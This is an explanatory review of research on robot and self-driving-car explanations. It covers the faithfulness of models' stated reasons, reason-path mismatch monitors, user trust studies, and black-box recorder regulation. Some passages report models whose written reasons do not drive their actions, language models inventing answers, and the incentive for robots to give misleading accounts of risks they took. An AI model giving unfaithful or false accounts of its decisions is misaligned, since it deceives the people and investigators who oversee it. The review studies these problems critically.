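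| Planner | Reason responded | Path responded | Both, and for the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained on path error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is two scenes, which could easily be luck. The lead in the middle column, 21 scenes against 10, is more convincing, but it concerns driving rather than faithfulness. Even though the planner was trained for consistency, its path responded to the hazard without a matching stated reason in 16 of those 21 scenes.

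None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, and Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect. They also tested the planners on recorded scenes, where the car's plan doesn't change what happens next, and name a simulator test as the next step.

### Driving without waiting for the reason

Writing out a reason takes time, during which the car keeps moving. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) asked whether a driving model needs to use its written reasons when choosing a path, or whether learning to write them is enough. They trained three versions of a model on the same 3.8 million driving events. One wrote a reason and used it to choose the path. Another, TacitVLA, also learned to write reasons, but the part of the network that produces the path had no access to them. The third was trained without reasons.

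| Version | Driving score in simulation | Time until the path was ready |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its reason before acting | 52.3% | 269 milliseconds |
| TacitVLA | 52.5% | 127 milliseconds |
| Trained without reasons | 46.4% | 127 milliseconds |

At 20 metres per second (45 mph), a car travels nearly three metres in the extra 142 milliseconds. TacitVLA got the full benefit of reasons on the overall score without reading any. That fits the odd result for Alpamayo 1.5, whose path hardly changed when its text was deleted. However, the version that read its reasons averaged 1.01 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 for both TacitVLA and the version trained without reasons. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they leave open whether reading the reasons improves safety.

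TacitVLA wrote no reasons during the driving tests because nothing used them. It could write them while the car follows the path, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this might help people interpret the car's behaviour, though they leave it to future work. Such a reason would fail the overwrite test by design, since the model would already have computed the path and replacing the reason with any other sentence would not change it. The reason might still be accurate, because it would come from the same internal representation of the scene as the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns of this situation, in which a faster model keeps the gains from training on reasons but loses their faithfulness.

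When a robot needs a memory, the text it writes can affect its later actions. In one simulated task, a robot has to press a button the right number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how often it has already pressed. TacitVLA adds each completed step to a written list, which it reads before its next action. It succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 8% for the version without the list. If someone changed an entry, the robot would probably press the button too many or too few times. The same model can therefore write some text that causes its later actions and other text that has no effect on the current one, so anyone logging the text would have to record the two kinds separately.

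### Concepts that the planner has to use

One way to make a stated reason part of a decision is to build a planner that can decide only from such reasons. CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, takes this approach, using concepts rather than sentences. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a classifier into the middle of an existing planner to turn the planner's internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last stage of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path, and a screen shows them to the driver.

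As the developers describe the design, the explanations are therefore part of the decision. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer, states in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on these concepts, and reports that driving performance fell by less than 1%. An engineer could run the overwrite test by setting "close to cyclist" to zero and recomputing the path.

On a test drive in Las Vegas, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. This explanation faithfully gave the planner's reason for stopping, but the reason was false. The engineers learned from it which concept to investigate, but not what in the images had triggered it.

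Another car stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the safety driver took this as a sign that the planner had noticed the cyclist, although the display didn't indicate this. Further analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. The driver became more careful around cyclists. The useful information was the absence of a cyclist concept from the display. An ordinary model trained to write plausible sentences might well have written "stopping for the cyclist" anyway.

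The guarantee covers the planner but not the emergency brake, so the display could not have named the real cause of that stop. It also depends on each concept's score measuring what its label describes. A classifier's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might also rise for roadworks or a shadow, and the last stage would respond in the same way. The list of concepts is also fixed in advance, whereas a generated sentence could mention a fallen tree or a man with a ladder.

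### Catching a car that contradicts itself

Written reasons can be useful even when they aren't faithful. Training on them improved the driving in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and a conflict between a reason and the path is a warning that at least one of them is wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested the second use on 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulations of real drives. They first judged the reasons separately from the paths and found a third of them unreliable, usually because the reason mentioned something that wasn't in the scene. Reasons for staying in lane were mostly reliable (61 of 75), but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

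A monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and given 19 false alarms. The sample is small, and one annotator judged most of the reasons alone, but the difference between 27% and 3% is large. The monitor also needs no access to the network's internals.

Automatically checking whether a car's path matches the model's stated direction is difficult. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5 stated left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is close to chance. Some of the 84 apparent contradictions may be due to curves in the road, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up far to the right. Yu and colleagues' best monitor avoids this problem by measuring the path against the lane on the map. With that information, the four language models they tried as judges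 scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on a combined measure of missed mismatches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. With raw coordinates, they scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

The monitor can't replace checking whether the reasons themselves are correct, which people did by hand in this study. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. If the car had slowed down for it, the path would have matched the stated reason, and the monitor would not have flagged the error.

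## Experiments on what explanations do for people

A passenger who read Alpamayo 1.5's mistaken reason would probably have felt reassured by it. Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from how it affects the person who hears it, and researchers have mostly studied the two in separate experiments. Love and colleagues counted the false statements in their home robot's answers, but no users had to act on those answers. Most user studies give people explanations that the researchers wrote or know to be correct, then measure whether people can fix the robot or predict its next move, and whether they forgive or trust it.

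### When people want to know why

Wachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 participants 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot couldn't do. They asked participants whether and how the robot should communicate, for example by apologising, asking for help or explaining why it had acted as it did. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and successfully. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations.

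People seem to want explanations partly because a robot's behaviour surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey of 33 students and academics, who rated how much a kitchen robot's behaviour surprised them and said whether they wanted an explanation. The more surprised respondents were, the more likely they were to want an explanation, and they preferred short ones that stated the robot's intention.

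Body language doesn't easily replace a robot's explanation of a failure. In an online experiment from *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter, a two-armed robot, fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, which gave six versions with different clues to the cause. Participants wanted an explanation in all six. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, people also wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

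### What people ask a household robot

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people wrote in their own words. Each person watched four or five short videos of household robots, read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, and wrote questions about each video and report. The table shows six of the 12 question categories.

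| Subject of the question | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
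| What could go wrong | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

Only about one in ten of the questions were why-questions, whereas nearly all the questions about plans that Krarup and colleagues collected began with "why". The material that participants saw probably explains much of the difference. The household videos came from public demonstrations, in which the robots mostly did their jobs well. This is the only situation in which the 2024 study found little demand for why-explanations. Only a few of the written reports mentioned failures.

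Participants also rated how important it was that a robot be able to answer each of their questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Questions about what could go wrong had the highest average rating, 4.01, and why-questions had the second lowest, 3.58. Participants saw few failures, so the low rating for why-questions does not show that explanations matter little after a failure.

The common questions are simple, but a robot can answer them only if it has kept the right records. To answer "Did you check the smoke alarm was functional before you started cooking?", a robot needs a log of its checks as well as its actions. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such records may make up an answer.

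Participants' questions also differed by experience with robots. Among the 76 people with little experience, 23.3% of questions were about details of what the robot did, compared with 15.7% among the other 24. The more experienced group asked more about possible problems and how the robot makes decisions. Developers who test an explanation system only on other engineers may therefore see too few of the factual questions that newcomers ask.

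### Helping a stuck robot

When a robot gets stuck in a home or warehouse, the first person on the scene is unlikely to be an engineer. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what such a person needs to be told. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons. For example, the object might be hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. The researchers wrote explanations with different amounts of detail:

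| Group | Content of the explanation | What it would say about a hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | – |
| Action | The action that failed | The robot couldn't find the object. |
| Context | The failed action and the reason | The robot couldn't find the object because it is hidden. |
| Action and history | The last successful action and the failed one | The robot scanned the objects here but couldn't find the right one. |
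| Context and history | All of these | The robot scanned the objects here but couldn't find the right one because it is hidden. |

Seventy people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, took part, with 13 to 15 in each group. They first watched the robot succeed three times. Then they saw six failures without explanation, followed by twelve more with their group's type of explanation. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and the remedy. Das and colleagues measured how much each person's score improved between the two rounds.

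Context made the clearest difference. People given context improved more at identifying the cause of a failure than people told only which action had failed (p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.4% of the time). They also improved more than people given no explanation, both at identifying the cause and at choosing the remedy.

The evidence for including history is weaker. Das and colleagues recommend including both context and history, and the group that received both had the highest scores. But people whose explanations included history significantly outperformed only those who received no explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that mentioning the last successful action improves an explanation that already gives the reason.

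All these explanations were correct, and the ones with context made the solution almost obvious. Someone who reads that the carton is hidden can easily work out that they should move whatever is in front of it. So the experiment shows that a correct diagnosis helps novices much more than "couldn't find the object" does, but the robot still has to produce that diagnosis.

Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn data about the robot, such as its speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action, into a one-sentence explanation. They trained it on 60 simulated runs in a kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office. It produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time. Sometimes it gave the object's distance as the cause when the robot's controller had failed, which would lead a helper to move the object unnecessarily.

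In a second study, with 41 people, the network's explanations helped people identify causes about as much as the handwritten ones did, but their benefit for choosing remedies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The test favoured the network because the researchers had trained ten versions and picked the one that did best on the same 12 office runs that participants then saw. They report only average scores, so we can't tell what people did when an explanation was wrong.

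### Wording, timing and length

A robot can also build explanations from templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks. Templates are as safe as Koeman and colleagues' dictionary, but they can be as clumsy as the answers of the robot that collected gearbox parts. Wachowiak and colleagues point to an experiment by LeMasurier and others that compared templates with a language model's explanations for a robot controlled by a behaviour tree. Any such comparison has to score accuracy and readability separately.

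*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that explained failures after they happened with one that predicted and explained them in advance. People found the advance explanations easier to understand and better timed. They also trusted the predictive system more and thought it more intelligent. An early warning also gives people time to help, for example by moving a cup closer before the robot tries to grasp it.

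An explanation that suits a newcomer is likely to annoy someone who has heard it ten times. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built software that keeps a list of what each user has probably learned from earlier explanations, such as the fact that the robot can't reach everything on the table. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers an item after time t as

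P = e^(−λt),

where λ sets how quickly the person forgets. If λ were 0.05 per day, for example, the estimate would be 70% after a week and 22% after a month.

The most reliable version first writes a full explanation, then searches the user's list for related items and shortens the explanation only if it finds some. It cut the explanation by 39% when the user had heard about the topic a week earlier, by 26% after a month, and by less than 5% for new topics. A simpler version, which put the user's whole list into a single prompt, shortened explanations by about two thirds after a week, whether or not the user knew anything about the topic.

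Gebellí and colleagues simulated the conversations without real users, and they plan a long-term study with people. The notes they gave their software already contained the root cause, so the experiment didn't test whether the software could find one. The software also treats everything a user has heard as something the user has learned. If a patient interrupted a nurse while the hospital robot was explaining that its motor had overheated, the nurse would still get the shorter explanation next time.

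### A robot that opens medicine bottles

People also use explanations to decide how far to rely on a robot. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied this using a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. The task is hard to explain from video alone because a viewer can't see how hard the gripper pushes or squeezes.

People wearing a glove with force sensors first demonstrated how to open three bottles, 64 times in all. One bottle had an ordinary cap, one had to be pushed and twisted, and one had to be pinched and twisted. The robot learned two things from the demonstrations:

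- **A touch model**, which predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. A gripper and a human hand produce very different readings, so one neural network converts the robot's readings into the human equivalent. Another then predicts what the person would have done next.
- **A sequence of steps**, which works like a grammar. A grammar determines which words can follow one another, and this one determines which actions can, with a probability for each option. A typical "sentence" is approach, grasp, push, twist, let go, move, grasp again, and so on until the robot pulls off the cap.

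A planner combined the touch model with the grammar by looking for the action that best fitted both the grammar and the forces. The robot tried to open five bottles, two of which it had not practised on, 31 times each. The combined planner succeeded significantly more often than the touch model or the grammar alone. Those two did about equally well overall, but the touch model did better with the pinch-and-twist cap and the grammar did better with new bottles.

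Edmonds and colleagues then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display of the planned steps, the forces on the gripper, or both. After each video, the last group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle, from 0 to 100. Afterwards they watched a new video without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each group with the one that saw only the videos.

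| Explanation | Trust in the robot | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and forces | Higher | Better |
| Steps only | Higher | Better |
| Forces only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Better |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that raise trust the most are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to its performance. The touch model was important for opening the most difficult cap, yet showing people its data didn't raise their trust. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. People who saw the steps didn't differ significantly from those who saw the forces on either measure. The group that saw both displays also gave the highest trust ratings, and the robot performed best when it used both parts.

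The text summary helped people predict the robot's actions without making them trust it more, so understanding a robot doesn't always lead to trusting it. Edmonds and colleagues count good predictions as a second measure of trust, but a person can accurately predict that a robot will fail.

Everyone saw one success and one failure, so the displays raised trust without adding evidence of success. They may have shown viewers that the robot was following a sensible procedure, which is a fair reason to trust it more, or they may just have looked impressive. Researchers could test this by showing another group an equally detailed display of steps that the robot wasn't following.

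### Blame after a broken norm

Sometimes a robot works as intended and people still object to what it did. Suppose that a care-home robot detects a crash and enters a resident's room without knocking. (The example is invented.) It could give the resident either of these answers:

- **Causal explanation:** "I came in because my microphone picked up a loud crash."
- **Justification:** "I came in without knocking because making sure you weren't hurt was more important than your privacy."

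Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, compared justifications with mere explanations in three experiments with 3,596 participants. The robots faced conflicts between norms, so whatever they did would break one of them. A justification mentioned both the norm that the robot broke and the one it put first. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice. Phillips and Malle infer that people blame the robot for the particular action but still give it credit for being able to make such decisions.

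Research on human behaviour is consistent with this. *Not so bad after all?*, by Korman, Cusimano and colleagues, draws on a theory of blame in which people who do something bad on purpose can reduce the blame by giving a socially acceptable reason.

Justifying a risky choice can also restore less trust than admitting an error. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored every aspect of trust that the researchers measured, while explaining the choice restored only people's belief in the partner's ability, not in its goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

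Putting the mission first is a kind of justification, because it appeals to a goal. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, though, because Phillips and Malle compared two ways of accounting for a deliberate choice, while Kox and colleagues compared a choice with a mistake. A justification may be the best answer for a robot that chose to break a norm, and still leave it less trusted than a robot that made a mistake.

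This gives companies an incentive to mislead customers. If a robot knowingly took a risk, its maker would keep more of the customer's trust by having it claim that it hadn't detected the danger. The Tempe crash had both kinds of cause, because the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and Uber had deliberately delayed its braking. An account that mentioned only the software's failure would contain nothing false, and people would probably find the crash easier to forgive.

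Other studies found that a robot's explanation makes little difference to how people judge it. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour as serving itself, serving others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. Which explanation it gave had no significant effect on the judgements of people who watched it on video. People in the same room as the robot held it less responsible for some of its behaviour when it appealed to what was normal, but their trust did not change significantly. These results may not contradict Phillips and Malle, because an experiment with thousands of participants, like theirs, can detect effects too small to matter much in practice.

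People wronged by a robot may also want more than an explanation. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down, either by performing badly or by acting immorally. It then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Apologies did poorly in a study of robot navigation, *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), where people preferred explanations that cited a constraint. For instance, a robot might say that the corridor was too narrow.

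### Trust without accuracy

A plausible explanation can raise trust even if it is false. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied how people react to an offer that seems too generous, a cookie plus two dollars. Without a good explanation, people tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. In earlier experiments, the person or robot explained the offer by saying they had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues suspected that this was implausible coming from a robot, so they repeated the experiment and measured plausibility. Plausible explanations reduced suspicion, while an implausible one lowered trust and made people less willing to accept the offer.

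People could tell that the cookie story was false because they know that robots don't eat, but few could recognize a false statement about a laser scanner.

Experience can partly correct a false impression. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing a task of their own. At first, those who had received an explanation of the robot's behaviour paid more attention to their own task, which suggests that they trusted the robot more. The difference disappeared after several trials. Survey answers didn't reflect these changes. *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners* (Chi and Malle, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about robots that learn from people.

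If so, explanations affect trust most when people have seen little of the robot, as with a passenger on a first ride or a bystander in a corridor. Experience also does little to correct people's trust when failures are rare, since someone could ride in a driverless car every day for a year without encountering a stopped school bus.

### Comparing trust with reliability

One reply to this problem is to stop treating more trust as a success in itself. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that explanations should produce calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how well the robot actually performs. In an invented example, people without an explanation expect a delivery robot to succeed 60% of the time, and people with an explanation expect 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the robot:

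| Actual success rate | Error without explanation | Error with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 points too low | 10 points too low |
| 60% | None | 20 points too high |

A study that measured only trust would show the same 20-point gain in both cases. Edmonds and colleagues compared the groups only with one another. They knew how often their robot opened each bottle, so they could also have compared people's ratings with its success rates, although a trust rating of 60 isn't quite a prediction that the robot will succeed 60% of the time.

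People's trust has to match the robot's reliability at each function as well as overall. A hospital robot may navigate well but recognise fallen patients badly. An explanation that increased trust in everything it did would then make people worse at deciding when to check on it.

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* also recommends combining a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. In such a test, supervisors could watch a series of deliveries and step in whenever they expected the robot to fail. A good explanation would lead them to step in more often before failures and less often before successes, whereas one that only raised their trust would lead them to step in less often before both.

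Such a test could also show whether it matters if an explanation is true. The researchers would give some supervisors true explanations and others false but plausible ones. If both groups trusted the robot equally but the second group missed more failures, measuring trust alone would not reveal the harm.

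## Flight recorders for robots: the ethical black box and the law

After an accident, nobody can check the account given by a robot or its maker without a record of what the robot sensed and did. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry a device modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and data about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators need this data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible.

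### One entry from the recorder

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. They call the recorder ethical because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one. The recorder itself makes no ethical judgements. It holds three types of record:

- **Meta data:** a single record naming the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it.
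- **Data data:** a single record of how many entries the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- **Robot data:** the entries about what the robot sensed, did and decided. When the memory is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest one.

The draft includes this sample of robot data from a small wheeled robot:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | Date and time |
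| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54, 002:102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| irSe | 0.23 from sensor 6, 0.15 from sensor 7, 0.05 from the other six | Infrared distance sensors |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20 and the reason for it |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum, a number computed from the rest of the entry to reveal damage |

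According to a comment beside the sample, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. The entry records this only as the number 20 and the words "obstacle detected". Manufacturers choose their own decision numbers, so an investigator would need this manufacturer's list to learn that 20 means a left turn. With the list, the entry is much more useful than the log of the corridor robot's stop, because it links an action to a reason and includes the sensor readings at the time.

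However, the draft doesn't require any of this. The only compulsory parts of a robot data entry are bookkeeping, such as the time and the checksum. Sensor readings, movements, decisions and reasons are all optional. Manufacturers can add their own fields, but the draft has no standard field for force data, which was the best evidence of why a simulated arm dropped an object.

The suggested timing suits slow robots. The recorder would store movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and a user's commands whenever they occur. It could miss events that fall between two entries, such as an object slipping out of a gripper or the one second for which Uber's software held back the brakes in Tempe.

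Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues hope the record will help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A separate program that works on a copy of the data would avoid this.

### A staged accident in a warehouse

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a recorder by staging an accident. Volunteers acted it out in February 2024, and two investigators who hadn't seen the script then tried to explain it. The robot was a powered exoskeleton that a worker wears on the arms to lift heavy boxes. Its recorder stored 12 values a second, including readings from muscle sensors, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the position and torque of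 each elbow.

In the story, Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes on working alone, against his manager's advice, until a box falls on his face. He recalls that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself.

The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log. For Paul's accident, every value in the log had dropped to zero, so they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the script included a power cut. For the scuffle, the log showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in this finding. The log also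 took only one reading a second, which is quite slow for detecting a shove.

The paper describes the zeros as unambiguous evidence of a power loss, yet it also recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on, because zeros could mean that the recorder had failed. The witnesses helped to confirm the power loss. Paul remembered the exoskeleton not responding, and the paramedic found Paul's arm held stiff. The log couldn't show why the power had failed. The exercise doesn't measure how much the recorder contributed, since no other team investigated the same accident without it.

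The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They thought reading the log before the interviews would have led to better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even though it contains only part of what happened.

### Asking the record questions

*Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, by Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, proposes software that would let investigators question the record in ordinary language. The software, designed at Oxford, would store the robot's knowledge and recorded events as a network of linked facts. It would find the facts that resemble the terms in a question, and a language model would use them to write an answer. It would also store the conversation, so an investigator who had just asked about a particular hour could ask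 "Did you work alone?" without specifying the hour again.

In their imagined example, a robot arm has injured someone. The investigator learns that the arm was doing an assembly task between 10 and 11 a.m., that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29, and that the arm detected unusual forces at 10:34. This narrows an hour of data to about five minutes but doesn't identify the cause. The forces could have come from the collision itself or from a jammed part that had made the arm swing.

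Kunze and colleagues present a design but do not test it. They list faithfulness as one of its unsolved problems, because the language model may reason badly from correct facts. Showing the log entries behind each answer would at least let the investigator check it.

The voluntary standard IEEE 7001 grades robots and other autonomous systems on this kind of openness. It has a separate scale for each group of people, with five levels above zero. The levels for users are:

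1. A manual with general principles and example situations.
2. Interactive training material.
3. A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done.
4. An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation.
5. Continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

A care robot that can answer "Why did you just do that?" would reach level 3. For accident investigators, the levels depend mainly on the recorder. A robot that logs its decisions ranks above one that logs only its inputs and movements, and one that also logs its reasons ranks higher still. The sample entry would do well because the words "obstacle detected" give a reason. A robot that explains its actions fluently but keeps no data can score well for users and badly for investigators.

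### What European machines will have to record

The European Union is about to make some recording compulsory. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) takes over from an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' table of corrected dates. Annex III of the European Union's text contains two recording duties:

| | Interventions and software versions | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
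| What to record | Data about any intervention, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Data on how software-based safety systems reached their decisions |
| Which machines | All to which the hazard applies | Those with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy |
| How long | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |
| For whom | A national authority that makes a reasoned request | A national authority that makes a reasoned request |

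A machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether authorised or not. This evidence would help when a robot misbehaves after someone has altered a setting, as in the SPINE trial.

The duty to record decisions covers safety functions, such as stopping for a person, and probably not a planner's choice of route. It may not apply at all to a robot that follows fixed rules, like the one that stopped for packing tape, because its behaviour doesn't evolve. The annex doesn't specify which data to record or how often. If the state of the art makes one of the annex's objectives unattainable, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

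Both records serve only to show that the machine meets the safety requirements, so an injured worker or an insurer would need another legal route to see them.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act more broadly requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU safety law.

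The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, so Article 12 will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Recorders in driverless cars

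For road vehicles, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires a data storage system for automated driving, and Regulation 160 covers ordinary crash recorders. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists both as completed, with further steps on crash recorders due in March 2027 and November 2028.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a data storage system. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But one of the two instruments, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other instrument, a global technical regulation that the United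 States helped to develop, would not automatically change US law, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the storage system keeps two kinds of data. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as someone switching the driving system on or the car leaving the conditions it was designed for. The other is a continuous record from around the time of a trigger such as a collision, including the car's movement and sensor information. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

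The draft global regulation also addresses two weaknesses of the 2022 draft for social robots. Manufacturers would have to use standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret the data, so the meaning of a code such as 0020 would no longer be private. They would also have to protect the data against manipulation. The social-robot draft specifies only a non-cryptographic checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but anyone who altered an entry could compute a new checksum to match.

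### Storage

Suppliers have objected to the cost. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European association of car-part makers, warns that requiring non-essential data would inflate storage bills and complicate vehicle designs. How serious this is depends on the data. A sample image in the 2022 draft takes up 307,200 bytes, which gives these rough amounts for one camera:

| What the robot keeps | Amount |
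|---|---|
| One image every 10 seconds | 2.7 gigabytes a day |
| 30 images a second | 796 gigabytes a day |
| 30 images a second for 14 seconds around one event | 0.13 gigabytes |
| Six force readings, 1,000 times a second, at 4 bytes each | 2.1 gigabytes a day |

Continuous video takes a lot of storage, especially if a company has to keep it for a year. Force data take up less space than one image every ten seconds, so storage is a poor reason for leaving them out.

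Overwriting old data limits how much a recorder stores, but it can destroy evidence. With the timing suggested in the 2022 draft, a recorder with room for 400 entries would overwrite everything within about 11 minutes. Saving only the data around a trigger avoids this, provided that something sets off the trigger. A collision usually will, but a car driving past a stopped school bus without touching anyone might not, nor might a gripper losing its object without detecting the loss.

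More sensitive triggers can record too many events. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) objects that a sudden-deceleration trigger would go off so often in lorries that the data could not be stored for several months. The UN working group was still discussing near misses in March 2026, according to notes listed by GlobalAutoRegs. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a British study, describes choosing a dataset that covers near misses as an open challenge. A robot in a building could have a button that lets any bystander save the last few minutes of data, which would partly solve the problem.

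### Privacy and trade secrets

The 2022 draft has fields for camera images and microphone clips, so a home robot's recorder could hold pictures of a family and parts of their conversations. Numerical data can be sensitive too. The exoskeleton's log was meant to include readings from Paul's muscles, which the investigators wanted in order to judge whether he had pushed a colleague, but the sensors had not worked. Recorders can protect workers after an accident, but they can also help employers monitor them day to day.

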